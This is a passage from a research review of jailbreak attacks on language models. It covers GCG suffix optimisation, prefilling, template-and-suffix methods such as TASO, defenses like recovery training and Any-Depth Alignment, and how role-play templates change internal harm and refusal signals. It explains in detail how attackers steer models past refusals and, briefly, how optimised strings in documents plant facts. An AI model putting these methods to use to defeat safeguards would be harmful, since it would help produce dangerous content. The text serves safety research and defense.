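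Two experiments by Qi and colleagues show that much of a model's safety behaviour depends on the first few tokens of its response. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Six training steps raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the early tokens changed most. In the second, they repeated this kind of fine-tuning but added a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values and barely constrained later tokens. The attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it.

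The most direct test is prefilling, in which someone who controls the software writes the first tokens of the response and lets the model continue. Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the opening of a harmful answer. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, which made 42.1% of responses harmful, while 40 tokens raised this only to 57.0%.

### What GCG optimises

An attacker who can't write the start of the response can look for an input that makes the model write it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built GCG to do this. For a request *Q*, the attack searches for the token suffix *s* that minimises

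$$-\log p(o\mid Q\oplus s)$$

where *o* is a fixed opening of a few words and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. Minimising this quantity, the loss, is the same as maximising the probability that the response starts with *o*. At each step, GCG uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token in the suffix, tries a random selection of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

For the bookshop chatbot that must not reveal endings, *o* might be "Sure, here is how the novel ends". Zou and colleagues considered aiming at a complete answer instead, but a request usually has many acceptable answers, and a suffix fitted to one answer would not work for other requests. Aiming at only the first word was not enough, because a suffix that told the chatbot to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word. They therefore chose an opening that agrees to the request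 and repeats it, reasoning that a model in a state where this is the most likely opening would probably go on to answer.

Shallow alignment explains why that was a reasonable bet, but the objective covers only the opening. The probability of an opening is the total probability of every complete response that starts with it, useful or not. A search can therefore lower its loss by making useless responses with the right opening more likely.

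### When the model agrees and then doesn't answer

The bookshop chatbot could begin with the target phrase and then apologise and decline. It could also stop after the phrase, move on to the novel's publication history, or observe that good endings resolve the main conflict. All of these responses would have a low loss, but none would reveal how the book ends.

Wang and colleagues call this target string overfitting, where the search becomes very good at producing the target words but the rest of the response stays poor. They attribute this to long optimisation over a very large set of possible suffixes, and they measure the chance of a compliant opening separately from the chance that the response then succeeds.

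*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) measured how common these failures are. The researchers ran 800 GCG attacks on four models, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and labelled every response by hand. A response counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused but gave responses that were incomplete or did not address the real request. Existing automatic judges often missed these failures. They put the success rate on Gemma-2 as high as nearly 40%, when the true rate was about 10%.

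Lower loss did not help. Direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and off-target responses took their place, and more than 80% of attacks still failed. The researchers then prefilled the target phrase, which satisfies GCG's objective perfectly without any search. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher. Overfitting is therefore only part of the explanation, since the failures remain even when there is no search to overfit. Zhu, Amos and colleagues describe the objective as misspecified, meaning that it rewards something other than what the attacker wants.

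Three differences may explain why their result looks at odds with the 42% to 57% that Qi and colleagues obtained by prefilling. Qi and colleagues prefilled the beginning of an actual harmful answer rather than a polite preamble, used an older model and relied on GPT-4 as the judge, all of which would tend to raise the success rate.

*AmpleGCG* (2024) tracked suffixes during GCG searches and also found that a suffix's loss was a poor guide to whether it worked. A program that keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss can therefore throw away successful ones.

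The problem also appears when no one is trying to get past a refusal. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) adds optimised strings to documents so that a model will accept a fact stated there over its own belief. In the failures, the model stated the planted fact and then argued against it, and this happened more often with items that had a lower loss. Extending the target with a full stop and the end-of-turn marker prevented the retraction. This works when the whole answer is a couple of tokens long, but not for an explanation of several paragraphs.

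The same paper looked for an opening phrase that would commit the model to the planted fact, the way "Sure" is meant to commit it to answering, and found none. For short questions, the effect was almost entirely on the first token of the answer. For open-ended prompts, the largest effect came at about the fifteenth token and the planted fact appeared at about the twenty-second, so an objective that covers only the opening doesn't reach either.

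GCG's objective targets only the opening words of a response, but the search sometimes finds suffixes that also control what follows. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analysed more than 1,000 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2. Many raised the success rate even when the response already began with a prefilled agreement, so their effect could not have come only from producing that agreement. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* suggests that some suffixes switch off the model's internal refusal mechanism instead of forcing particular words.

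### Aiming at meaning instead of a fixed phrase

Because a fixed phrase is a poor proxy for a good answer, several groups have kept the token-level search but changed its target. Zhu, Amos and colleagues made the smallest change, replacing the standard phrase with openings that suited each model and that it tended to follow with a full answer. GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. The newer models had probably learned to correct themselves after the usual phrases but not after others. An attack's success therefore depends on which opening it targets, as well as on whether that opening sounds compliant.

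*SEMINAR* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement for an exact match. Its loss rewards responses close in meaning to the target, so many phrasings of agreement can count. It also corrects a problem in how the standard loss treats early tokens.

Two suffixes can have the same loss but produce different responses. Suppose the target has five tokens. One suffix gives every token a probability of 0.6, and another gives the first token 0.081 and each of the others 0.99. Both give the whole target a probability of about 0.078, so their losses are the same. If the software always picks the most likely token, the first suffix produces the whole phrase, but the second probably fails at the first word, where a refusal can easily have a higher probability than 0.081. Although SEMINAR aims at meaning, it also gives the early tokens the most weight and lowers the weight gradually along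 the sequence.

*Semantic Representation Attack Against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also targets meaning rather than an exact phrase, and reports an average success rate of 89.4% across 18 models. *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes the target phrase and guides the search by a judge's estimate of how unsafe the response is. With each method limited to 100 search steps, this attack succeeded on an average of 71.9% of requests across six open models, 23.5 percentage points more than the best competing method. The limit puts GCG at a disadvantage, since it normally runs for about 500 steps, so the comparison shows that the new search is faster, but not how much it would gain over GCG at full length.

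Huang and colleagues used a judge of the response to guide token-level search, which brought it closer to template methods such as PAIR and TAP. They still needed gradients, and therefore access to the model's weights.

### Training that reaches further into the response

If safety training mainly affects the first words of a response because its examples refuse there, a developer can add examples in which the refusal comes later. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. During training, the refusal began at a random point within the first 100 tokens in half of the cases and at the start of the response in the other half. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples together with ordinary requests, then attacked it again.

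| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, second set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Divergence from the base model rose at later positions, and the model lost little of its general ability. But GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests, so a model that recovers from a bad start can still fail on an input that was not in its training.

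The improvement also shrinks as the harmful prefill gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled models with between 25 and 2,500 tokens of harmful answers. In models without extra training, 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted short prefills well but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. On Gemma-2-9B, recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues used raised refusals after 500 tokens from about 1% or less to between 47% and 61%, depending on the set of requests. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues conclude that such training makes models fail later in the response but does not prevent the failure.

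Their method, Any-Depth Alignment (ADA), leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model is writing, the software periodically copies the conversation and inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Because safety training has taught the model to decide at that marker whether to refuse, it often refuses in the copy, and the software then stops the real response. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after prefills of 500 tokens. Gemma-2-9B refused between 79% and 94% of the time at the same depth.

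A second version uses a simple classifier to read the model's internal state at the inserted marker, without generating any text. It caught nearly 100% of harmful responses at every depth up to 2,500 tokens and flagged almost no ordinary ones. Even models that carried on writing therefore contained the information that the response had become harmful, but its effect on the next token was shallow.

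Subtracting these refusal rates from 100% does not give attack success rates. For the models without ADA, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so a model that continued with vague or useless text would count as not refusing. A 2,500-token prefill also mainly tests how far into a response safety training reaches, since the attacker has already supplied most of the answer.

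Other researchers have changed the training itself. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, worked with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They started with three open models from which others had removed the safety training, and presented the pairs in order from easy to hard. To see how deep the effect went, they took 200 unsafe responses and measured how much less likely training had made each token:

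$$\delta_t=\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(t)}{p_{\text{after}}(t)}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the token at position *t* of the unsafe response, given the request and the tokens before it. The subscripts refer to the model before and after training.

Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the ordered one. With natural logarithms, these values mean that a typical unsafe token became about 27 and 8,000 times less likely, respectively.

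Prefilling became less effective, but by less than those figures might suggest. Its success rate fell from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama-3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5-9B. This is probably because *δ* tracks the exact words of particular unsafe responses, and a model can put the same content in other words.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse while randomly suppressing the models' internal refusal signal at different layers and positions. They report that this reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, including prefilling.

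In models that reason before they answer, safety training can also act on the reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that the trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety requests, and stays low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and then a decision before it replies. The effect of this training peaks around the decision and fades afterwards. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, although the training had also made the reply itself more resistant. The response therefore still has a critical point, but it comes later than the first word.

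### Does the opening still decide the response?

Deeper training weakens the claim, mainly for compliant openings. A refusal at the start almost always prevents harm, even in a model with no safety training, as the 1% and 2% rates for the base models show. A compliant opening has a less consistent effect. It led to harm in about half of cases on Llama-2-7B-Chat, less often under the strict standard that Zhu, Amos and colleagues applied, and in only 3% to 5% of cases after recovery training. Its effect therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

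A model that can recover from a bad opening can also still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues attacked Gemma-2-9B with the genetic algorithm AutoDAN, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on the original model and 94% on the version with recovery training. The recovery examples put a harmful opening after a plain harmful request, so the model learned to detect that its answer did not fit the question. A template also changes the question's setting, so a harmful continuation may look like a fitting response to everything before it.

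## How does a template guide the rest of the response?

TASO alternates between refining a template and searching for a token suffix. Wang and colleagues base this design on the argument that a suffix mainly controls how a response opens, while a template, which stays in the model's input throughout, can also influence whether the response goes on to answer the request.

### Splitting success into two probabilities

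Wang and colleagues sort the tokens that might open a response into two sets. Set *A* holds compliant openings, such as "Sure" or "Here's", and set *B* holds openings such as "Sorry", which usually lead to a refusal. If *x₁* is the opening and *E* = 1 means that the judge counts the response as a success, then

$$\Pr[E=1]=\Pr[x_1\in A]\,\Pr[E=1\mid x_1\in A]+\Pr[x_1\in B]\,\Pr[E=1\mid x_1\in B]$$

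The equation is exact as long as every possible opening belongs to one of the sets. Wang and colleagues expect the part for set *B* to be small, because a model that begins by refusing rarely goes on to answer. But Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, saw some models refuse in their first sentences and then answer anyway. If such cases are rare, the attack success rate is roughly the chance of a compliant opening multiplied by the conditional success rate, the share of responses with a compliant opening that go on to succeed.

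Suppose the bookshop chatbot that must not reveal endings starts its response by complying 80% of the time. If 70% of those responses go on to give the ending, the tester succeeds 56% of the time. If 88% do, the tester succeeds about 70% of the time. Responses that start with a refusal would add only 0.4 percentage points, even if one in 50 of them went on to give the ending.

The tester could also reach 70% by getting a compliant opening every time while the conditional success rate stays at 70%. The tester therefore cannot tell from the overall rate which of the two probabilities a change to the prompt has improved.

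Each probability also limits how much raising the other can help. If the conditional success rate is 70%, even a suffix that always produced a compliant opening would succeed only 70% of the time. If a model opens compliantly once in a thousand attempts, raising the conditional success rate from 70% to 88% would raise overall success from 0.07% to 0.088%, a difference too small for any ordinary test to detect.

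Conditional success depends on many choices made after the initial agreement to help. Suppose a response can go off course at five points and stays on course at each with a probability of 93%. It then succeeds about 70% of the time. Raising the probability at each point to 97.5% gives 88%, so a template that has a slight effect at each point can make a large difference overall. A scene in which everyone has finished the book could have that effect, because it would be natural to discuss the last chapter throughout.

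A token suffix also stays in the input while the model generates each token of the response, so this alone cannot give templates an advantage. Any advantage must come from what the text means or from what the search rewards. TASO's suffix search rewards only the first word of the response, by default "Sure", while its template search uses feedback from full answers.

### The result on Llama-2-7B

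To test the argument, Wang and colleagues ran the suffix search with two templates: the hand-written one that TASO starts from and the refined one it ends with. They used 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B, among responses that began with a word such as "Sure", "Okay" or "Here", the share that a classifier judged successful rose from 70% with the starting template to 88% with the refined one. They also report an improvement on Llama-2-70B.

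The two figures match Wang and colleagues' overall success rates for the same two methods on Llama-2-7B. If both sets of figures describe the same responses, nearly all of those responses must have opened compliantly under both templates, and the gain came almost entirely from what followed the opening. This is the best evidence for their argument, though it depends on that assumption.

A conditional success rate can mislead when two templates get compliant openings on different requests. Suppose a weak template gets compliant openings on only the 20 easiest of 50 requests and succeeds on 16 of them, or 80%. A better template gets them on 45 and succeeds on 33, or 73%. The better template succeeds on about twice as many requests but has the lower conditional success rate. This distortion is unlikely if almost every response opened compliantly under both templates, because the two rates then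 cover nearly the same requests.

With only 50 requests, a 70% success rate means 35 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. For 88%, or 44 successes, the range is about 76% to 94%. The 18-point difference could be as small as 2 points or as large as 34.

The refined templates also made compliant openings more likely, though only slightly in absolute terms. On Llama-2-70B, before any suffix search, the log probability of "Sure" as the first word rose from about −12 to −10. With natural logarithms, that is an increase from about 6 in a million to 45 in a million. The refined template gave the suffix search a better starting point, but the search still had to raise the probability much further.

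It is less clear which feature of the refined templates helped. Wang and colleagues credit the directions that TASO writes after observing failures. In their other tests, on Llama-3-8B, success rose markedly with the number of directions added in each round but hardly changed with the number of responses that the attacker model read first. Success was 88% with GPT-4 Turbo as the attacker model and 94% with the much smaller Qwen-7B, a difference well within the margin of error.

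If accurate diagnosis of failures were the main cause, reading more responses and using a stronger attacker model should probably have helped more. A long list of generic directions might work nearly as well, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. They also refined each template on the same request they tested it on, so the 88% does not measure how well a refined template works on new requests.

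### Removing one half of the method

Wang and colleagues also ran TASO with only template refinement or only suffix search. The first version changed the template and added no suffix. The second kept the starting template and searched for a suffix to follow it, restarting when a search failed. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Target model | Template refinement only | Suffix search with the starting template | Both |
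|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 70% | 88% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 74% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88% | 78% | 90% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 86% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 86% | 78% | 90% |

Template refinement alone never succeeded on the six Llama models, but it worked on most requests with the other three. This fits with overall success being the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability of success given that opening. Even after refinement, Llama-2-70B rarely begins with "Sure", so without a suffix its conditional success rate makes little difference. On Gemma-2-9B and the distilled DeepSeek-R1, the template could evidently produce a compliant opening by itself, and refining it worked better than searching for a suffix to append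 to the starting template.

The zeros make templates look weaker than they are, because the method stopped after 45 queries per request on those models, while the suffix search could use up to 50,000. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Both numbers may be accurate, but they measure different things. Even for 45 queries, no successes on 50 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. AutoDAN-Turbo, which also uses only readable text, reached 37% on Llama-2-7B with a larger budget, so the zeros apply to TASO's template refinement and not to templates in general.

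The suffix search in the middle column ran after the hand-written template, so comparing that column with the last one shows the value of refining a template, not of having one. On Llama-2-7B, GCG with no template scores 44% in the published HarmBench results, compared with 70% for suffix search after the hand-written template. The two searches used different settings, but the gap suggests that the hand-written template contributed much of the 70%.

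Refinement raised success rates by an average of about 16 percentage points across the nine models. Without Llama-3-8B, where success rose from 10% to 88%, the average gain is 8 points.

The 10% on Llama-3-8B is probably too low to be a fair baseline. Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG without a template on the same model and succeeded on 35% of the 200 standard HarmBench requests, from which Wang and colleagues drew their sample. Geisler's search tried 512 candidates per step and aimed at a full opening phrase, while TASO's tried 128 and aimed only at "Sure". Wang and colleagues adapted the hand-written template from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), which reports 100% success on Llama-3-8B with a fixed prompt and a random search for a suffix, though with different requests and judging.

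The jump on Llama-3-8B also doesn't show that the template guided the rest of the response. The search with the starting template averaged 47,805 queries per request, close to its limit, so most searches ran to the limit. Wang and colleagues say that on Llama-3 the search has trouble making the target opening likely at all. Most of the failures may therefore have been failures to produce the opening, in which case the refined template helped mainly by making the opening easier to reach. A conditional success rate for Llama-3-8B would settle this, but Wang and colleagues measured it only on the two Llama-2 models.

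Refinement seems to have lowered the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B. The search with the starting template succeeded on all 50 requests, while the full method succeeded on 44. This loss is at least as hard to explain by chance as the gain on Llama-2-7B, so anyone who accepts the gain as real should also take the loss seriously. One possible explanation is that directions added to fix one failure can cause another, or distract a model that already answers well.

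The full method's result on Gemma-2-9B is also uncertain. The ablation lists 90%, which matches the figure Wang and colleagues report for a different collection, AdvBench, but their HarmBench figure for the same model is 98%. If the other two figures in that row come from HarmBench, the full method's lead on this model is larger than the table shows.

Wang and colleagues retested the full method on 200 requests for six models and got similar results, including 88.5% on Llama-2-7B. They did not retest the versions with one half removed, so the sizes of the gains are still estimated from 50 requests each. The target models date from 2023 to early 2025, and developers have changed their safety training considerably since then. The results are better evidence of how templates and suffixes interact than of how often either would succeed today.

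### Why a good template and a good suffix may not combine

If a template and a suffix did separate jobs, a program could optimise one, then keep it fixed while optimising the other. Wang and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B, taking templates from four existing methods and searching for a suffix to follow each one.

| Template method, followed by suffix search | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 32% |
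| TAP | 36% |
| PAP | 26% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 30% |
| TASO, alternating between the two | 88% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the template staying fixed in the second stage, so the program cannot repair it when the suffix search fails. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the hand-written template also stayed fixed and reached 70%. All four combinations also did worse than GCG with no template, which reached 44%.

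More likely, the four methods produced templates that worked poorly on this model to begin with. PAIR, for example, searches for a prompt that succeeds by itself, and on Llama-2-7B it rarely finds one. The suffix search then has to start from a failed prompt, which may have changed the request so much that even a compliant response does not answer it. TASO's templates keep the request and change the text around it, and its suffix search gives the program feedback on which failures remain when the response opens compliantly. Wang and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

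The comparison shows that a readable template does not necessarily raise the conditional success rate. The effect depends on the template's instructions and on how well it preserves the original request.

### Whether a suffix can do the same

Evidence shows that changes to the suffix search can also improve the response beyond its opening. Zhu, Amos and colleagues replaced GCG's usual target phrase with openings that suited each model, and broke down the failures by type. Their figures allow a rough version of the same calculation if we treat every response that did not refuse outright as having a compliant opening. The last column divides the success rate by the share of these responses.

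| Target model | Opening that GCG aimed for | Did not refuse outright | Succeeded | Succeeded, among those that did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Standard phrase | 28% | 13% | 47% |
| Llama-2-7B | Chosen for the model | 30% | 24% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard phrase | 54% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B | Chosen for the model | 76% | 55% | 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Standard phrase | 96% | 11% | 12% |
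| Gemma-2-9B | Chosen for the model | 83% | 42% | 51% |

With the standard opening, Gemma-2-9B tended to agree and then not answer. Without a template, a better opening raised its conditional rate about fourfold, even though outright refusals became more common. On Llama-2-7B, almost all of the gain came after the opening.

Geisler and colleagues went further and stopped using the target phrase as the search's goal. At each step, their program samples a few responses, scores them with a judge and favours changes to the suffix that shift probability towards the more successful ones. It still edits single tokens, and the suffix stays 20 tokens long. On the 200 HarmBench requests, the success rate rose from 32% to 56% on Llama-2-7B, from 35% to 73% on Llama-3-8B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. Scoring during the search covered at most the first 128 tokens of a response, while the final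 test covered 512, so the gains extended beyond the text scored in the search.

A suffix search guided by whole responses can therefore avoid some of the weakness that Wang and colleagues attribute to suffixes. A template method guided only by the opening words might have the same weakness.

The two kinds of text may still act differently. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* traced where a GCG suffix has its effect in a small Gemma 2 model. Blocking the suffix's influence on the formatting tokens between the user's message and the response made nearly every jailbreak fail, even when the response was forced to start with a compliant word. Blocking its direct influence on the words of the opening phrase caused failure only occasionally.

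A second experiment used 300 pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same requests. The researchers copied the model's internal signals at the formatting tokens from the successful attempt into the failed one, and most of the failures became successes. Copying signals from the response as well helped a little more, with most of the added benefit coming from its first few tokens.

A suffix can affect an entire response, but it seems to do so mainly by changing the model's state just before the response begins. A template could work in the same way, or the model could keep drawing on the template's text as it writes each sentence. The results for Llama-2-7B fit both possibilities. Wang and colleagues give one example that favours the second. In it, the distilled DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, goes through the template's directions one at a time and uses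 them to decide what to include in its answer. One example cannot show how common this is, or whether models without written reasoning do something similar.

### Better answers or only fewer refusals

A judge can count a detailed response to the request as a success even if the details are wrong. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) separated a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well, and found that rewriting prompts the way jailbreaks do makes the answers worse. A template that raises the conditional success rate may therefore make the model more willing to help but less capable.

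Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with harmless questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions in mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get answers, and checked whether the answers were right. They counted accuracy only among the responses that did not refuse. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

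$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

PAIR reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves about 94% of these problems, so a loss that large leaves it solving fewer than one in ten. TAP also caused one of the largest losses on these problems, although its attacker model was instructed to preserve the core of each question. GCG, which leaves the question unchanged, got past refusals about as often as TAP but reduced accuracy much less. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP both got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

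These losses count against the idea that templates improve the whole response. In some of these tests, PAIR got a non-refusing response almost every time, but the content of the responses got much worse. Adding a scene around a question can leave less attention for the question, and rewriting the question can drop a number or change a condition that the answer depends on.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar gap with harmful requests. They compared the share of requests where at least one response avoided stock refusal phrases with the share where a model acting as judge found a specific and convincing answer. On Llama-2-7B, PAIR scored 88% by the first measure and only 8% by the second, while GCG scored 34% and 18%. A hand-written science-fiction template, used once per request, scored 48% and 30%. As a rough comparison, PAIR's templates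 turned non-refusals into useful answers much less often than GCG's suffixes did, while the science-fiction template did so slightly more often.

Dividing one of these scores by the other gives only an approximate conditional success rate. On Vicuna-7B, persuasion prompts scored 92% for avoiding refusal phrases but 100% for useful answers, because the judge accepted some responses that included a refusal phrase. The budgets were also small, with at most nine responses per request for PAIR and half the usual number of search steps for GCG.

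The quality loss has shrunk in newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with biology questions. The loss from role-play and similar templates fell sharply between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and stayed in single digits on the stronger models. These templates wrapped each question without rewriting it, which probably also kept the loss below PAIR's. GCG's suffixes caused almost no loss on any of the models. Among the jailbreaks that did not use ciphers, those that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more, which may matter for methods such as TASO that lengthen their templates in each round.

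Zhu, Wang and colleagues mainly measured whether the added text makes a model worse at answering. In the failures on Gemma-2-9B, however, the model agreed and then held back, so a suffix can leave a model's ability intact and still get a useless response. For recent open models, getting a compliant opening may be most of the task. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that forcing one was often enough by itself, though some reasoning models resisted more.

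### How much of the claim holds

Experiments have shown that getting a compliant opening and getting a useful answer are separate problems, since Gemma-2-9B nearly always began by complying but rarely gave a useful answer. They have also shown that the wording around a request can change what follows a compliant opening. TASO's refinement improved the rest of the response on Llama-2-7B, while PAIR's rewriting often made it worse. The claim that a template guides the response continuously, in a way a suffix cannot, is an inference from how these models process text and from a single example of written reasoning.

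A direct test would let the model use the template while writing the first 20 tokens, then block the template's influence on later tokens while leaving the request visible. If the answer continued as before, the template would have had its effect at the start, as GCG suffixes mostly seem to. If the answer turned into a refusal or changed subject, the model would have been relying on the template throughout. Running the same test on suffixes optimised for whole responses would show whether the difference between templates and suffixes comes from the readable text or only from how researchers optimised them.

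## What does role-play change inside the model?

A role-play template usually states the harmful request openly, yet the target model answers a request it would refuse without the template. The role-play may keep the model from detecting the harm, or the model may detect it and still comply. The response can look the same in both cases, so researchers have looked for the difference in the model's internal state.

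### Competing objectives

The older explanation, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these objectives can conflict. A jailbreak can exploit these competing objectives with a prompt to which a refusal would break an instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text.

According to Wei and colleagues, the DAN prompt works because its many directions for playing the character draw on the model's training to follow instructions, and because it asks for a label at the start of each answer. In the text the model learned from, a refusal would rarely follow such a label. They tested this explanation on GPT-4 by changing only the content of the instructions. GPT-4 answered requests that it normally refused when told to start with an enthusiastic phrase, but not when told to start with a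 neutral greeting. Rules that excluded the usual refusal phrases also worked, and reversing those rules removed the effect on every request in the set.

Claims that a request is for education or research fit the same explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists them as cases of competing objectives because they strengthen the pull towards helping.

Wei and colleagues also described mismatched generalisation, where a model can understand a kind of input that its safety training never covered. Their clearest example is encoded text, but an elaborate fictional scene could also be unlike anything in the safety training. If so, training on more scenes should help. Competing objectives would remain. Wei and colleagues argue that this conflict comes from what developers train the model to do, and that making the model larger will not remove it.

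Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests that Wei and colleagues tested against the leading models of early 2023. This shows that the ideas help find weaknesses, but it doesn't show what happens inside a model when a role-play template works.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

At each layer of a model, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer updates. To find how a model represents a property, researchers average the hidden states for inputs that have it and subtract the average for inputs that don't. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers then add this direction to the hidden states while the model runs, which they call steering, to test whether it affects the output.

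Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Earlier research had found a direction for refusal, which many researchers assumed also represented harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the user's message and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the model starts to answer.

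At the end of the message, the model's internal state for harmful requests that it went on to answer mostly resembled its state for other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting tokens that follow the message, just before the answer, it resembled the state for harmless requests that the model had accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The state therefore reflected harmfulness at the end of the message and whether the model would refuse at the end of the formatting tokens. When Zhao and colleagues left out the formatting tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3-8B, and by about 15 to 17 percentage points on the other two models.

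They then checked that the two directions have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and fixed the possible replies, so that "No" meant harmless and a word of agreement meant harmful. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to agreement. Steering it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", which is consistent with that direction making refusal words more likely without changing the model's judgement of harm.

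Zhao and colleagues collected successful jailbreak prompts and measured whether the model's internal state at the end of each message was closer to its state for harmful or harmless requests. The table gives the share that were closer to harmful requests.

| Target model | GCG token suffixes | Templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
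| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

On the two Llama models, templates succeeded even though the model's internal state still marked the request as harmful. On Qwen2-7B, nearly half of the successful templates changed the internal state so that it no longer marked the request as harmful. Persuasion often did this on all three models, perhaps because it rewords the request itself. No single explanation therefore covers every readable jailbreak.

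### Where the signal weakens

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) examines what role-play changes inside a model between the request and the answer. The study used four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B), 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, and four hand-written templates. The templates set the request in an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study.

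For each harmful request, they wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. For the bookshop chatbot that must not reveal endings, the pair could be "How does this novel end?" and "How does this novel begin?" Comparing the model's representations of the two requests removes most of the information about the topic and leaves the part related to the rule.

Without a template, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With a template, the refusal rate averaged across the four templates was between 0% and 10.4%. The academic template kept refusals to 1.5% or less on every model, while refusals with the historical template reached 21%.

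Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how much of the difference between harmful and benign requests survived the template. They averaged the hidden states over a group of requests, once for the tokens of the request and once for the formatting tokens just before the answer. If μ is such an average, the harmful-benign contrast without a template is *r* and the contrast with a template is *δ*:

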